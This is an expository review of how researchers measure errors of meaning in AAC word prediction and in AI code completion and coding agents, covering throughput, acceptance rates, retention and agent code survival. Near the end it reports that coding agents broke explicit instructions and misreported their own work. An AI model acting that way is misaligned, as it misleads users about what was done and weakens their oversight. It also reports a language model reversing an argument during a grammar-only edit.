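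Two messages in 18, or one in nine, would be a lot in daily life, but two are too few to prove that SpeakFaster was the cause. If two of the 30 messages were bound to go wrong whichever keyboard he used, both would fall among the 18 SpeakFaster messages by chance about 35% of the time.

His reported speed of 6.5 words per minute includes the faulty messages. If all the messages were about equally long, leaving out the two with serious errors would lower it to 5.8, which is still over 40% faster than his usual keyboard. Leaving out all six faulty messages would lower it to 4.4, only 8% faster. How much SpeakFaster helped him therefore depends heavily on whether the minor errors matter. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may affect how others see a user's communication or cognitive abilities.

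When he copied messages and used the word-replacement feature, he found the word he wanted 58% of the time, compared with 71% in the simulation. The researchers take this to mean that he sometimes failed to choose the correct word when it was on the list.

### Copying a sentence or composing one

SpeakFaster's errors were found only because the participant was copying. In a copying task, researchers know the intended message, so they can find every difference and judge whether it matters. Knowing the intended text, Alharbi and colleagues found in their phone study that 7% of 1,238 automatic corrections were wrong. One participant typed "sholid" for "should" and the software changed it to "solid". Another typed "ma" for "am" and got "man". Participants left 36% of the wrong corrections in place, either because they didn't notice them or didn't care enough to fix them.

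The researchers can't tell which, and other copying tasks have the same problem. The message isn't something the participant wants to say, and nobody will act on it. Participants in the phone study earned a dollar for the whole task, and 60% of them said they had typed as fast as they could. They may have let errors pass that they would have fixed in a message to a friend. But the correct text was on the screen the whole time, which makes a wrong word easier to spot than in ordinary writing. The error rate in a copying task could therefore be higher or lower than in real use.

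Some copying experiments can't measure uncorrected errors. Roy and colleagues required participants to fix every mistake before moving to the next phrase. This makes speeds easier to compare, because nobody can go faster by leaving mistakes in, but a wrong suggestion shows up only as lost time.

In a composition task, participants write their own messages. This is closer to real use because they have to think of what to say while operating the tool, and the SpeakFaster volunteers were slower than usual only when they did both. But there is no reference text to check the messages against. Alharbi and colleagues explain that composed messages also vary widely between people, and that participants can finish sooner by entering gibberish or short, easy words. Some researchers ask crowd workers to judge composed text. Crowd workers can spot a misspelling, but they can't know that a participant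 whose message reads "I want to go home" meant "I do not want to go home".

The SpeakFaster study therefore has no error rates for composed messages, where it would be most useful to know whether the tool got the meaning right. Participants also had to keep each reply under ten words and leave out personal information, which excluded much of what an AAC user most needs to say accurately, such as which medicine caused a bad reaction.

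Several of the replies that volunteers composed themselves took more actions with SpeakFaster than typing every character would have. Cai and colleagues suggest that people were correcting errors and changing their minds. But someone who reads five suggestions may choose one because they like it better than what they had planned to say, or may settle for it because the sentence they wanted would take too long to enter. The text and keystrokes would be the same in both cases, although only the second person has sent a message that doesn't say what they meant.

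Researchers could partly get around this by asking volunteers who can speak to say their message aloud before typing it, which would give each composed message a reference text. AAC users could review their messages afterwards and mark the ones that came out wrong. This review would take effort and rely on memory, so it would miss any change of mind the person had forgotten, but it would at least produce an error rate for messages that people wanted to send.

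### Throughput: one number for speed and accuracy

Even when the reference text is known, researchers have to decide how to weigh speed against errors. Zhang, Zhai and Wobbrock (2019), in *Text Entry Throughput*, give the example of one method that reaches 13.2 words per minute with 4.8% errors and another that reaches 16.7 with 7.2%. Neither is better on both counts. Their solution borrows from Claude Shannon's theory of information. It treats the person and the keyboard together as a noisy channel and asks how much information gets through each second:

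throughput = [*H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)] × characters per second

*H*(*X*) is the information in an average character of the reference text, which is 4.09 bits for English letters and spaces. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about the intended character that remains after the reader sees the typed one. It is zero if there are no errors.

Errors remove more information than their share of the text would suggest, because the reader doesn't know where they are. In Shannon's example, a channel that sends 1,000 binary digits per second and flips one in a hundred transmits 919 bits of information per second, rather than 990.

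To estimate the uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues line up the typed text with the reference and count the characters that the typist left out, added or replaced. In their worked example, a person copies "my watch fell in the water" as "my wacch fell in water" and "prevailing wind from the east" as "previling wind on the east". The copies contain seven omissions, two substitutions and 46 correct characters. The remaining uncertainty is 0.85 bits per character, and subtracting it leaves 3.24 bits of information per character. At four characters per second, the throughput is 12.95 bits per second.

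Throughput's designers paid people to type on a laptop in five different ways, from extremely carefully to as fast as physically possible. Speed and error rates changed a lot between conditions, but throughput stayed nearly constant, as they had intended, varying by only about 3% around its average. Researchers can therefore use it to compare two keyboards even if one group of participants was more careful than the other.

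But throughput measures how well characters are transmitted, and some characters matter more to the meaning than others. Estimating a separate probability for every possible typing mistake would take an enormous amount of data, so the calculation treats all substitutions alike. "I do not want to go hime" and "I do now want to go home" each contain one wrong letter, and if they took the same time to type, they would have the same throughput. Zhang concedes in a blog post, *Evaluating text entry on the information level using throughput*, that these shortcuts mean the result is "no longer a theoretically justified measure". Even a full set of probabilities wouldn't account for meaning, because it would show how often people type *w* for *t* but not how the mistake changes a sentence.

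The measure also gives a higher score to a user who types "go home" and accepts "I want to go home" when they meant "I do not want to go home". Seven of the 24 characters are missing, so the measure counts 17/24 of the information as transmitted, or 2.90 bits per character. At two seconds per action, the throughput is 3.3 bits per second, against 2.0 for typing the correct sentence in full. The reversed message scores about 60% higher, the same margin as with Wobbrock's adjusted speed, because the two measures apply the same penalty when the only errors are omissions.

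Throughput may add little information beyond speed. When Alharbi and colleagues calculated it for their phone study, it correlated almost perfectly with words per minute (0.94) and had almost no correlation with the error rate (0.02). They attribute this to the shortcuts in the calculation. Another likely reason is that their participants left errors in only about 1% of characters, so errors could barely lower throughput.

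### Whether suggestions change what people write

So far, an error has meant a difference between the output and a message that the person already had in mind. Suggestions could also influence the message itself, which Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos studied in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020). Roy and colleagues summarise the result as showing that people who see word suggestions tend to write more predictably. A predictable sentence may still be what the writer meant, so this alone isn't evidence of errors of meaning.

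Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested for a change of opinion. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 a language model to use however they liked. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Heavy users were also more likely to say their essay was less creative and not in their own voice.

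Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Of the 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all for generating text, and 12 of those refused to let it write any of the essay. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness might well let the model do more of the writing, and would probably have written a neutral essay anyway. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, although the light users would dilute any effect. The complaints about voice are harder to explain this way, because they come from the writers' own judgement of the finished essays.

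In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had language models revise essays without the writers making any choices. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar. They used embeddings to measure how each revision differed from its draft. The students' revisions made small changes in many different directions, while the models' revisions moved much further and mostly in the same direction, even when the instructions asked for minimal edits.

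Distances between embeddings can reflect style as well as meaning, but in one example the meaning clearly changed. A student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Asked to correct the grammar, Anthropic's Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It dropped the "perhaps" but kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, even though the reason given now supports the opposite view. The new version is fluent, and a student skimming it for grammar could easily miss the reversal.

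However, no student saw these revisions. The comparison assumes that writers would accept the model's text whole, but many would read it and object. It shows how often a model's edits put the meaning at risk, but how many changed meanings reach a reader depends on how well writers check the edits.

*Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), a study of synthetic voices for AAC users, cites this work as a sign that users' worries about losing authorship are "not merely speculative". That seems fair as a warning, but a model has far more room to change an argument in an essay of several paragraphs than in a six-word reply. AAC users, though, have a stronger reason to accept an imperfect sentence, because rewriting it could take minutes. To find out which difference matters more, an experiment would have to record what each person wanted to say before any suggestions appeared,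 assign the suggestions at random, and ask afterwards whether the message was still theirs.

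## What listeners and AAC users make of fast but inexact messages

An AAC user with a nearly right sentence on the screen can send it at once or spend time fixing it. To study this choice, researchers have asked listeners how they react to inexact messages and asked AAC users what they will give up for speed.

### Stored messages in shops and salons

Many AAC devices store sentences that the user has written in advance and can play with a few key presses. *Implications of Pragmatic and Cognitive Theories on the Design of Utterance-Based AAC* (McCoy, Bedrosian and Hoag, 2010) summarises a series of experiments on what happens when a stored sentence doesn't quite fit. Service workers watched scripted videos of a customer who used AAC. In some videos, the customer played the stored sentence unedited after about 4 seconds. In others, the customer took about 90 seconds to edit the sentence so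 that it said exactly what was needed. The workers filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes, and the researchers also examined how the workers would respond and whether the customer's request succeeded.

The 90-second delay is based on a fairly fast user. A person who types 10 words per minute can enter 15 words in that time, but someone who scans at 2 words per minute can enter only 3.

The researchers based their kinds of mismatch on the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice. He argued in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain rules: give as much information as the listener needs and no more, say what they believe to be true, stay relevant, and be clear and brief. An inadequate message gives too little information. An excessive one gives too much, though all of it is on topic. A partly relevant message includes something off topic, and a repetitive one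 breaks the rule of brevity. The researchers added a rule about speed, because an AAC user can often keep one rule only by breaking another.

The examples below are invented, for a customer who wants a large-print cookbook for beginners. The rankings come from the experiments.

| Message | Delay | Invented example | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | 4 seconds | I want a cookbook. I want a large-print cookbook for beginners. | first |
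| Excessive | 4 seconds | I want a large-print cookbook for beginners. I have never cooked, and my sister thinks I should learn. | middle |
| Inadequate | 4 seconds | I want a cookbook. | middle |
| Exact | 90 seconds | I want a large-print cookbook for beginners. | middle |
| Partly relevant | 4 seconds | I want a large-print cookbook for beginners. The film starts at eight. | last |

Fast, partly relevant messages ranked last in every experiment, and the customer's request was also less likely to succeed with them. Fast, repetitive messages ranked first and usually got the customer what they wanted. The order of the three message types in between varied.

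In 2008 the group showed 96 sales clerks bookstore conversations in which every message came quickly, so that differences in speed would not affect the ratings. The clerks rated the repetitive message highest, followed by the excessive, the inadequate and the partly relevant one.

Two experiments published in 2020, each with 80 service workers, covered a cinema, a convenience store and a hair salon. Repetitive messages again ranked first and partly relevant ones last, as the researchers had predicted. The delayed message ranked in between. The ranks of the inadequate and excessive messages varied with the setting, perhaps because a hairdresser needs more detail than someone selling cinema tickets. The researchers had predicted the same order in every setting, according to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants.

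A user in a shop will probably make a worse impression by spending 90 seconds removing a repetition than by leaving it in, but removing an irrelevant remark seems worth the wait. Whether to add a missing detail depends on the place. However, the workers were watching a recording, with no queue behind the customer, so they may have judged the 90-second wait more kindly than they would at a busy till.

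### Messages that are relevant but false

The experiments covered relevance, brevity and the amount of information, but left out Grice's rule about truth. Suppose the customer mistakenly plays a sentence stored on their device that asks for a large-print cookbook for vegetarians. The message is quick, short, complete and on topic, so a clerk would have no reason to rate it below the exact request, and might well rate it higher because it came 86 seconds sooner. The customer would get the wrong book or have to start again.

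A questionnaire about attitudes can't detect this kind of error, because the listener doesn't know what the customer meant. The researchers wrote the script and knew what the customer wanted, so they could have detected it just by including a false message and checking whether the customer's request succeeded.

McCoy and colleagues designed a prototype around the finding that relevance matters most. The prototype sorts stored sentences by the stages of a familiar event, such as arriving, ordering drinks and ordering appetisers at a restaurant. As the user moves through the stages, the screen shows the sentences that suit each one. This should reduce irrelevant messages and time spent searching. But the sentences next to the right one are then relevant too, so a diner who picks the wrong item from the list of appetisers will place an order that the waiter has no reason to question.

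### Settling for "good enough"

Waller and colleagues describe the same choice from the user's side in their account of typing with AAC. When a stored sentence doesn't fit, the user has to either send it anyway as "good enough" or rewrite the whole thing, because many devices make it hard to change one word in the middle. Errors take a long time to repair, which gives people a good reason to avoid unfamiliar tools. Some would rather work with a skilled human helper than a device, and accept that the helper will occasionally misinterpret them.

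Stored phrases work fairly well in shops and restaurants, where most of what people say is predictable. Annalu Waller and colleagues think such phrases work much less well in ordinary conversation, where each remark depends on the last and people adapt their stories to the listener. Waller has watched members of a user group in Dundee type out a recent experience for one person and then retype all of it for the next, even though their devices had saved it. The shop experiments may therefore be a poor guide to chats with friends.

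The team's prototype, GenieTalk, lets the user reuse part of an old sentence. It records everything the user has spoken and displays likely sentences between the rows of the keyboard, near the next letter. For example, the user can take the first five words of "I went home last night in a taxi" and add that the cat had brought home a bird.

Waller's speech is generally intelligible, but she uses AAC where people find her hard to understand. She has used GenieTalk on and off since 2019, and says it was the first time she felt she was communicating "with my voice, not with someone else's text". Another AAC user told her that he would want to keep his unusual syntax because it is part of how he wants others to see him. A system trained on other people's sentences might correct that syntax.

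This is a designer's opinion of her own system, and it concerns authorship more than accuracy. A sentence can be in the user's own words and still be false, as the one about the taxi would be if Waller took the bus last night.

### A model trained on one person's messages

In *I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write like one AAC user, the lead author, who lost his speech as a teenager and now types on his phone and shows people the screen. The study is an autoethnography, meaning that the researcher studied his own experience. For seven months, he recorded the messages he typed in face-to-face conversations, 19,764 in total. The team removed messages that he wanted to keep private or that a filter marked as offensive, and used the rest to adapt OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. For the next three months, his phone suggested how to finish his message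 after nearly every word.

He wrote 6,564 messages in those three months and accepted suggestions in 153 of them, or about 2%. In 114 of the 153, he took every word the model offered. Weinberg and colleagues see this as a sign of strong alignment between the model's output and what he meant, but it covers only the few messages in which he accepted anything. While helping a friend debug code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two. During more than two hours at an airport, he rejected all 130 suggestions.

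The suggestions he accepted weren't always what he had planned to say. When he was describing another autoethnography, the model added "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". He hadn't initially intended to say this, but he accepted it because it was accurate and helpful. He read the words and agreed with them, so this wasn't an unnoticed error.

Over time, he noticed the model pulling conversations towards familiar topics and vocabulary. He still felt mostly in control of how the app represented his voice, rating his control at 3.94 out of 5 on average. He also found the model's wording useful enough that he was willing to reply more slowly to use it. On the subway, he once delayed a reply about his research until the train reached a station and his phone had a signal, because he knew the model was good at summarising his work.

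His messages averaged 41.7 words per minute when he accepted suggestions and 31.4 when he didn't, though speeds varied widely. He chose when to accept suggestions, and often did so when explaining his research, so the two sets of messages may have differed in kind. He also types far faster than most AAC users, so he loses much less time by refusing a suggestion than they would.

The diary also notes that people often read his screen while he types, and have sometimes mistaken a suggestion for his own words before he had decided whether to use it. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." A wrong suggestion can therefore mislead a listener even if the user rejects it, and an acceptance rate would not reveal this.

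Recording his conversations also changed what he said. He swore less, avoided some of his darker jokes and once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. The model therefore learned from a more guarded version of him. A researcher who used those records to judge whether a suggestion sounded like him would also be comparing it with that guarded version.

### Giving up control to tell a joke

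Humour gives AAC users a stronger reason to let a model choose the words, because a joke has to come quickly. In *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven AAC users about humour and then tested four interfaces with five of them. In each interface, a language model followed the conversation and suggested jokes. One let the user select which earlier remarks the joke should respond to. Two let the user steer with keywords. The fourth was almost fully automatic. It displayed a joke, and the user could accept it, edit it or ask for another.

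Weinberg and colleagues conclude that AAC users are willing to trade control for speed when timing is critical. One participant did so even when asked about her own taste. In a conversation about ordering pizza, the researcher asked what she thought of pineapple as a topping, and she let the model answer that it was "like a funky dance party in your mouth". If she dislikes pineapple, the answer was false, though no less quick or funny. When the researchers asked how well the AI had matched her intentions, she said, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it."

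Only four people tried the automatic interface, and two of them liked it best. Another asked for new suggestions at least 24 times but used only three suggestions, all with edits. The fourth ignored the suggestions and typed every comment himself, apparently because his eye-gaze keyboard covered that part of the screen. All the conversations were role-play with a researcher, so a poor suggestion, such as a bad joke about pizza, would do no harm. People might be much less willing to let a model answer for them when they are talking to a doctor.

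The interviews don't clearly support the conclusion either. Four of the seven participants said expressing themselves well mattered more than timing. One of those four still called the automatic interface the best he had tried, because it was simple. People's stated priorities may not predict which tool they will choose when they have to use it.

Participants thought the interface that let them select earlier remarks best matched what they wanted to say, but none of them rated it as helpful for producing jokes. Selecting remarks gave them more control over the message, but it meant scrolling through a transcript, which was hard with a joystick or by gaze.

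### When a late message is no message

For some messages, being late is as bad as being wrong. According to *Telling tales*, a pause becomes awkward at 3 seconds, even between people who can speak. By that standard, the 4-second message in the shop experiments was late, and the 90-second one took 30 times as long as it should have.

Six of the seven people interviewed about humour said that a joke works only if it comes quickly, and that they always felt behind in conversations. One said he sometimes hears something funny while typing something else, and can't react without losing his sentence. Another said she sometimes has to "sacrifice what you would want to say" because it is too long. A delay can also create an error of meaning. If the listener asks a new question while a user is typing "yes" to the previous one, the listener will take the "yes" as an answer to the new question.

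In later work on synthetic voices, Weinberg and colleagues count both authorship and taking part on time as parts of a person's control over a conversation. On this view, a faster tool can give users more control even if they choose fewer of the words.

Hanson and Sundheimer (2009), in *Telephone Talk*, tested how often a message gets through. They used synthetic speech to telephone 100 randomly selected businesses and ask for their opening hours. Some calls began with a delay, and some included a floorholder, a short message that keeps the listener on the line while the caller prepares the next one. In 76% of the calls, the person hung up or failed to give the information. Most of the successful calls had a floorholder and no delay.

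A more accurate request wouldn't have helped with someone who had already hung up. The result also suggests a way to avoid choosing between speed and accuracy. A stored phrase such as "Please wait while I type" is fast, is very unlikely to misrepresent the user, and gives them time to write the exact message. It could keep someone on the phone, though the delay may still spoil a joke.

Most measures of accuracy leave out what a person never got to say. Suppose someone has ten things to say over dinner. A slow, exact tool lets them say four, all correctly, while a faster one lets them say eight, with one wrong. The error rate rises from zero to 12.5%, but the person gets seven correct messages across instead of four. Many people would prefer the faster tool, unless the error was about something serious, such as an allergy.

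*Individuals with neurodegenerative disease discuss values about the speed-accuracy trade-off* (Fried-Oken, Klien and Kinsella, 2023) reports a similar view among 66 people with neurodegenerative diseases. They were asked about six hypothetical situations involving brain-computer interfaces, which let people communicate through their brain activity. The participants said that speed, which engineers often treat as the gold standard for these devices, might not always matter most. They said their preference between speed and accuracy would depend on the message, the listener and the surroundings. Some already used AAC, while others were imagining a device they might need later.

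People who are almost completely paralysed also care about speed. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Communication*, most of those who explained their views said they would consider a brain-computer interface if it was at least as fast as their current aid, or if it was faster and offered the same functions. But reliability may matter more when someone has few other ways to communicate. According to *Communication Matters*, an article on devices for people with advanced ALS, patients say they would be satisfied with 15 to 19 words per minute. Many brain-computer interfaces reach only 2 to 5, yet most of their users are highly satisfied. The article treats very high reliability as essential for end-of-life decisions, such as whether to stop life-sustaining treatment.

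*How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition* describes people with ALS using captions from software trained on their own voices. The captions appeared at close to the speed of conversation but were often inaccurate, and people occasionally went back to slower but accurate AAC. They could choose to switch because they could see the errors in the captions.

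AAC users can't correct errors they don't notice, and neither ratings nor diaries can show how common these errors are. A clerk who finds a message slow or odd can say so, but doesn't know which book the customer wanted. Users can't report the mistakes they missed either, although they can say whether a sentence feels like their own.

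## Usage records from code completion and coding agents

Shop experiments and diaries cover few people, while code editors log what thousands of programmers do with each suggestion during their own work. These logs contain far more decisions than any laboratory could collect, but they don't show what the programmers wanted.

### What an editor can record

When a programmer using GitHub Copilot pauses, a suggestion appears in grey text at the cursor. Pressing Tab accepts it, and typing something else rejects it. The editor can log the suggestion, when it appeared and what the programmer did next. It can also check the file later and log whether the programmer edited or deleted the accepted code.

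Usage records can't show whether a programmer read a suggestion before accepting it. For *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues asked 21 programmers to complete tasks with Copilot, then watch recordings of their sessions and label what they had been doing between the logged events. One label, "deferring thought for later", meant accepting a suggestion with the intention of checking it afterwards. Programmers may do this because accepted code appears in colour, which is easier to read than grey text, or because they get one line at a time and want to see several together before judging them. The labels nearly doubled the researchers' estimate of the time programmers spent dealing with suggestions.

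Some acceptances therefore mean only that the programmer wanted a closer look. Rejections are ambiguous too. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) point out in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* that a rejected suggestion may still remind someone of the function they were trying to think of.

### The case for acceptance rate

The best evidence for acceptance rate comes from Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub, who compared Copilot's logs with programmers' opinions of the tool. In early 2022 they emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were using a free preview of Copilot in their everyday work. They received 2,631 responses and matched 2,047 of them to four weeks of usage records. Respondents rated 12 statements from 1 to 5, including "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot" and others on related matters such as satisfaction and being able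 to work without interruption. The researchers used the average rating to measure perceived productivity.

Acceptance rate correlated more strongly with perceived productivity (0.24) than any other usage measure, including the number of suggestions shown, the amount of code Copilot contributed per hour and every measure of retention. *Measuring GitHub Copilot’s Impact on Productivity*, a later journal version of the study, adds that the correlation appeared within each level of experience. This matters because differences in experience alone could have produced the overall correlation, as junior developers both accepted more suggestions and reported larger gains.

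A company can learn something about how its users feel from acceptance rate, which costs almost nothing to collect. Ziegler and colleagues recommend it for "coarse-grained monitoring", which seems about right. Its correlation with perceived productivity is 0.24, so it accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Only 12% of the people who received the survey email ended up in the analysis, and survey participants accepted slightly more suggestions than other users.

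The larger problem is that nobody checked the code. Acceptance and perceived productivity both depend on the programmer's judgement. A programmer who mistakes a wrong suggestion for a right one will accept it and feel it saved time, so an unnoticed error can raise both numbers. Programmers can also misjudge their speed. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding*, a critique of how companies evaluate these tools, cites a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they had expected to be faster.

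The weaker results for retention also suggest that perceived productivity doesn't depend mainly on correctness. If it did, code still in place after ten minutes should have predicted it better than code the programmer had only just accepted, but the correlation generally weakened as the interval grew. The journal version concludes that the benefits come from suggestions that are useful as a starting point, rather than from correctness as such. That is a sensible reason to like a tool, but a starting point helps only if the programmer then finds and fixes its errors.

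### What happens after the Tab key

In *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024) tracked suggestions after users accepted them. Ansible is a language for automating the setup and maintenance of computers. A Lightspeed user describes a task in ordinary words, and the tool writes about six lines of code that specify a module (the action to run) and its settings.

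The researchers analysed 62,099 suggestions to 3,910 people who had used the tool on at least two days. The users accepted 40,938 of the suggestions, or 65.9%, and then did the following:

| After acceptance | Suggestions | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Left it unedited | 24,811 | 60.6% |
| Edited less than half, same module | 5,672 | 13.9% |
| Edited less than half, different module | 306 | 0.7% |
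| Edited half or more | 2,713 | 6.6% |
| Deleted it | 7,436 | 18.2% |

Sahoo and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the strong acceptance rate, which includes only the first two rows. It comes to 49.1% of the suggestions shown, about 17 percentage points below the ordinary acceptance rate. The logs don't show why people deleted so many suggestions. They may have found the grey text hard to read and accepted it to see it better, or they may have been trying out different task descriptions.

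Strong acceptance is a clear improvement, but it can still misclassify suggestions in both directions. Users changed the module name in 1,710 accepted suggestions, and in 346 of those they replaced the full name with a shorter form, such as "debug" for "ansible.builtin.debug". The code does the same thing, but strong acceptance counts the suggestion as rejected. Word error rate penalises harmless paraphrases in a similar way.

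The opposite mistake, counting a wrong suggestion as a success, is more serious. Suppose a user asks Lightspeed to make sure the firewall is installed, and the suggested code names the right module but sets the firewall's state to "absent", which would remove it. Strong acceptance counts this suggestion as a success whether the user spots the error and changes one word, which is a minor edit, or misses it and changes nothing.

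Lightspeed's records are unusual because they include a short description of what the user wanted. But the edit analysis compares each suggestion with the user's final code, not with that description. Checking a sample of unedited suggestions against their descriptions would have given at least a rough estimate of how many errors users missed.

### Why retention can rise as checking gets worse

All measures of retention share this weakness, and a small calculation shows how misleading they can be. In the earlier invented example, users of tool B accepted 36 right suggestions and 18 wrong ones. The calculation assumes that they fix or delete every error they notice and leave everything else alone.

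| Errors noticed | Suggestions retained | Retention | Wrong share of retained code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 18 | 42 | 78% | 14% |
| 3 of 18 | 51 | 94% | 29% |
| None | 54 | 100% | 33% |

Retention of suggested code is highest when users notice no errors in it. A company that sees retention rise from 78% to 94% can't tell from that number whether its suggestions have improved or its users have become less careful.

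Ziegler and colleagues measured retention only up to ten minutes, and many errors take far longer to cause trouble. Measuring over a longer period should help, since a failed test or a customer complaint may expose an error that the programmer missed. But after a few months, programmers will also have rewritten plenty of good code for unrelated reasons.

### Choosing suggestions by their chance of acceptance

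A company can raise the acceptance rate of its code suggestions without improving them, by hiding the ones that users would probably reject. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, developed a way to do this using records of 168,000 Copilot suggestions to 535 programmers. On past data, their method could hide a quarter of the suggestions, and the programmers would have rejected 95% of those hidden.

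If programmers accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, hiding 25 in this way removes about one they would have accepted. That leaves about 29 accepted out of 75 shown, so the acceptance rate rises from 30% to 38% while the programmers get slightly less code from the tool. In *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023), GitHub credited better filtering with a 6% relative gain in acceptance rate.

Hiding suggestions can still help programmers, because reading a bad one wastes time. Mozannar and colleagues work out how likely acceptance has to be before a suggestion is worth showing:

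break-even chance = (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance)

Suppose a code suggestion appears without delay and takes 10 seconds to check. Writing the code by hand would take 60 seconds, and editing the suggestion would take 20. Showing the suggestion saves time on average only if the chance that the programmer accepts it is above 10/(60 − 20), or 25%. If the suggestion is wrong but nobody notices the error, no time is spent editing it, and the threshold falls to 10/60, or about 17%. The wrong suggestion therefore seems more worth showing than a sound one that needs some editing.

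The problem gets worse if the tool also uses the chance of acceptance to choose which of several suggestions to display. Mozannar and colleagues found that this can favour partial completions over complete pieces of code. This could happen, for example, if each line has a 95% chance of being right and the programmer accepts only flawless suggestions. A one-line suggestion would then be accepted 95% of the time and a ten-line suggestion about 60% of the time. The longer suggestion would supply about six accepted lines on average and the shorter about one, but a tool that ranks by chance of acceptance would display the shorter.

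According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested text that stays in the file. This gives long suggestions more credit and excludes text that programmers soon delete. The post doesn't specify how long the text has to stay.

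JetBrains, which makes code editors, uses a related measure called the ratio of completed code:

ratio of completed code = characters inserted by code completion / all characters written × 100%

de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, report what happened to both measures when JetBrains tested two kinds of model on its users. A filter hides suggestions that the user will probably reject. A trigger decides whether to request a suggestion in the first place.

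| Test | Users | Relative change in acceptance rate | Relative change in ratio of completed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | 278 | +46.5% | −9.6%, not significant |
| Filter, Python | 205 | +32.9% | −14.0%, not significant |
| Filter, Kotlin | 157 | +47.6% | −13.9%, not significant |
| Trigger, Kotlin | 3,511 | +2.7% | −2.4% |

In every test, users accepted a larger share of the suggestions they saw, while the tool wrote a smaller share of their code. The filter tests were too small to rule out chance as the cause of the fall in the tool's share of code, but the much larger trigger test found a small, statistically significant fall. Users may well have preferred this, since they also dismissed fewer suggestions. But a company that looked only at acceptance would have concluded that the filter made the tool nearly 50% better for Java and Kotlin programmers. The ratio of completed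 code corrects that impression, although it also counts right and wrong code equally.

### Predicting who will accept

Developers' acceptance of suggested code does not seem to depend mainly on whether the code is right. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, trained a model on 66,329 logged decisions at a large technology company. When they tested it on equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, it predicted the developer's decision correctly 92% of the time. The most important predictors were the editor version and the share of earlier suggestions the developer had accepted, neither of which shows whether a particular suggestion is right.

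Accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions of the editor, even though the company had confirmed that newer versions generally came with newer language models. Perhaps people who put off updates are also less picky about suggestions.

Other records also suggest that acceptance depends heavily on the person and the moment. Ziegler and colleagues found that acceptance varied with the time of day. Mozannar and colleagues predicted the decisions of their 21 programmers with 62% accuracy from the logs alone, and with 84% accuracy after adding the programmers' own labels for what they had been doing.

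Jiang and colleagues want to use their model to hide unwanted suggestions. The filter would hide the most from developers who usually reject suggestions and the least from those who usually accept them. Some developers accept often because the tool suits their work, but others may do so because they check less. Those who check less would still see wrong suggestions that the filter hides from more careful developers.

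### How much of an agent's code reaches a commit

Records from coding agents include users' requests and complaints in their own words, so they show more about what the user intended than a log of key presses does. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their conversations with agents. Each session is linked to a commit, a saved set of changes to a project, so the researchers could trace what happened to the agent's code line by line.

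In the September 2026 version of the data, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit. People deleted about 30%, and the agents rewrote most of the rest. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand and found nothing similar in the commit in 92 cases, so most deleted code did go unused.

In the first version of the data, from April, the figure was only 44.3%. Agents may have improved over those months, but the sample also changed. The number of projects more than tripled, and the share of sessions using Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

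Code survival is a form of retention, and it too depends on how closely people check the code. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% when the user and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues say the agent's work may have been better targeted in the first case, or users may have scrutinised it less.

Their security results make me-too approval of weak code harder to dismiss.

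A scanner for known security weaknesses raised 0.47 new warnings per 1,000 lines in the commits that agents wrote almost entirely, and 0.15 in the shared ones. The code that survived more often therefore also had more security warnings. This shows that high survival and poor quality can occur together. It doesn't prove that users checked less, because projects that people hand over to an agent may differ in other ways.

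The survival figures are probably too high, because sessions in which the user abandons all of the agent's work never reach a commit and so never enter the data.

### What users object to

Users in the SWE-chat data objected to the agent's work after about 46% of their prompts, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. They interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and the agent asked for clarification in only about 3%. Objections are useful evidence because they show the user noticed a problem, although some come from users who changed their minds.

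In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what such objections were about. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer pushed back, and human reviewers confirmed 93% of a sample. Of the 16,118 episodes, 38% involved the agent breaking an explicit instruction, 27% misreading what the developer wanted and 23% misreporting its own work, with some episodes falling into more than one group. More than a quarter of the sessions came from the April version of SWE-chat, so the two studies partly share their data.

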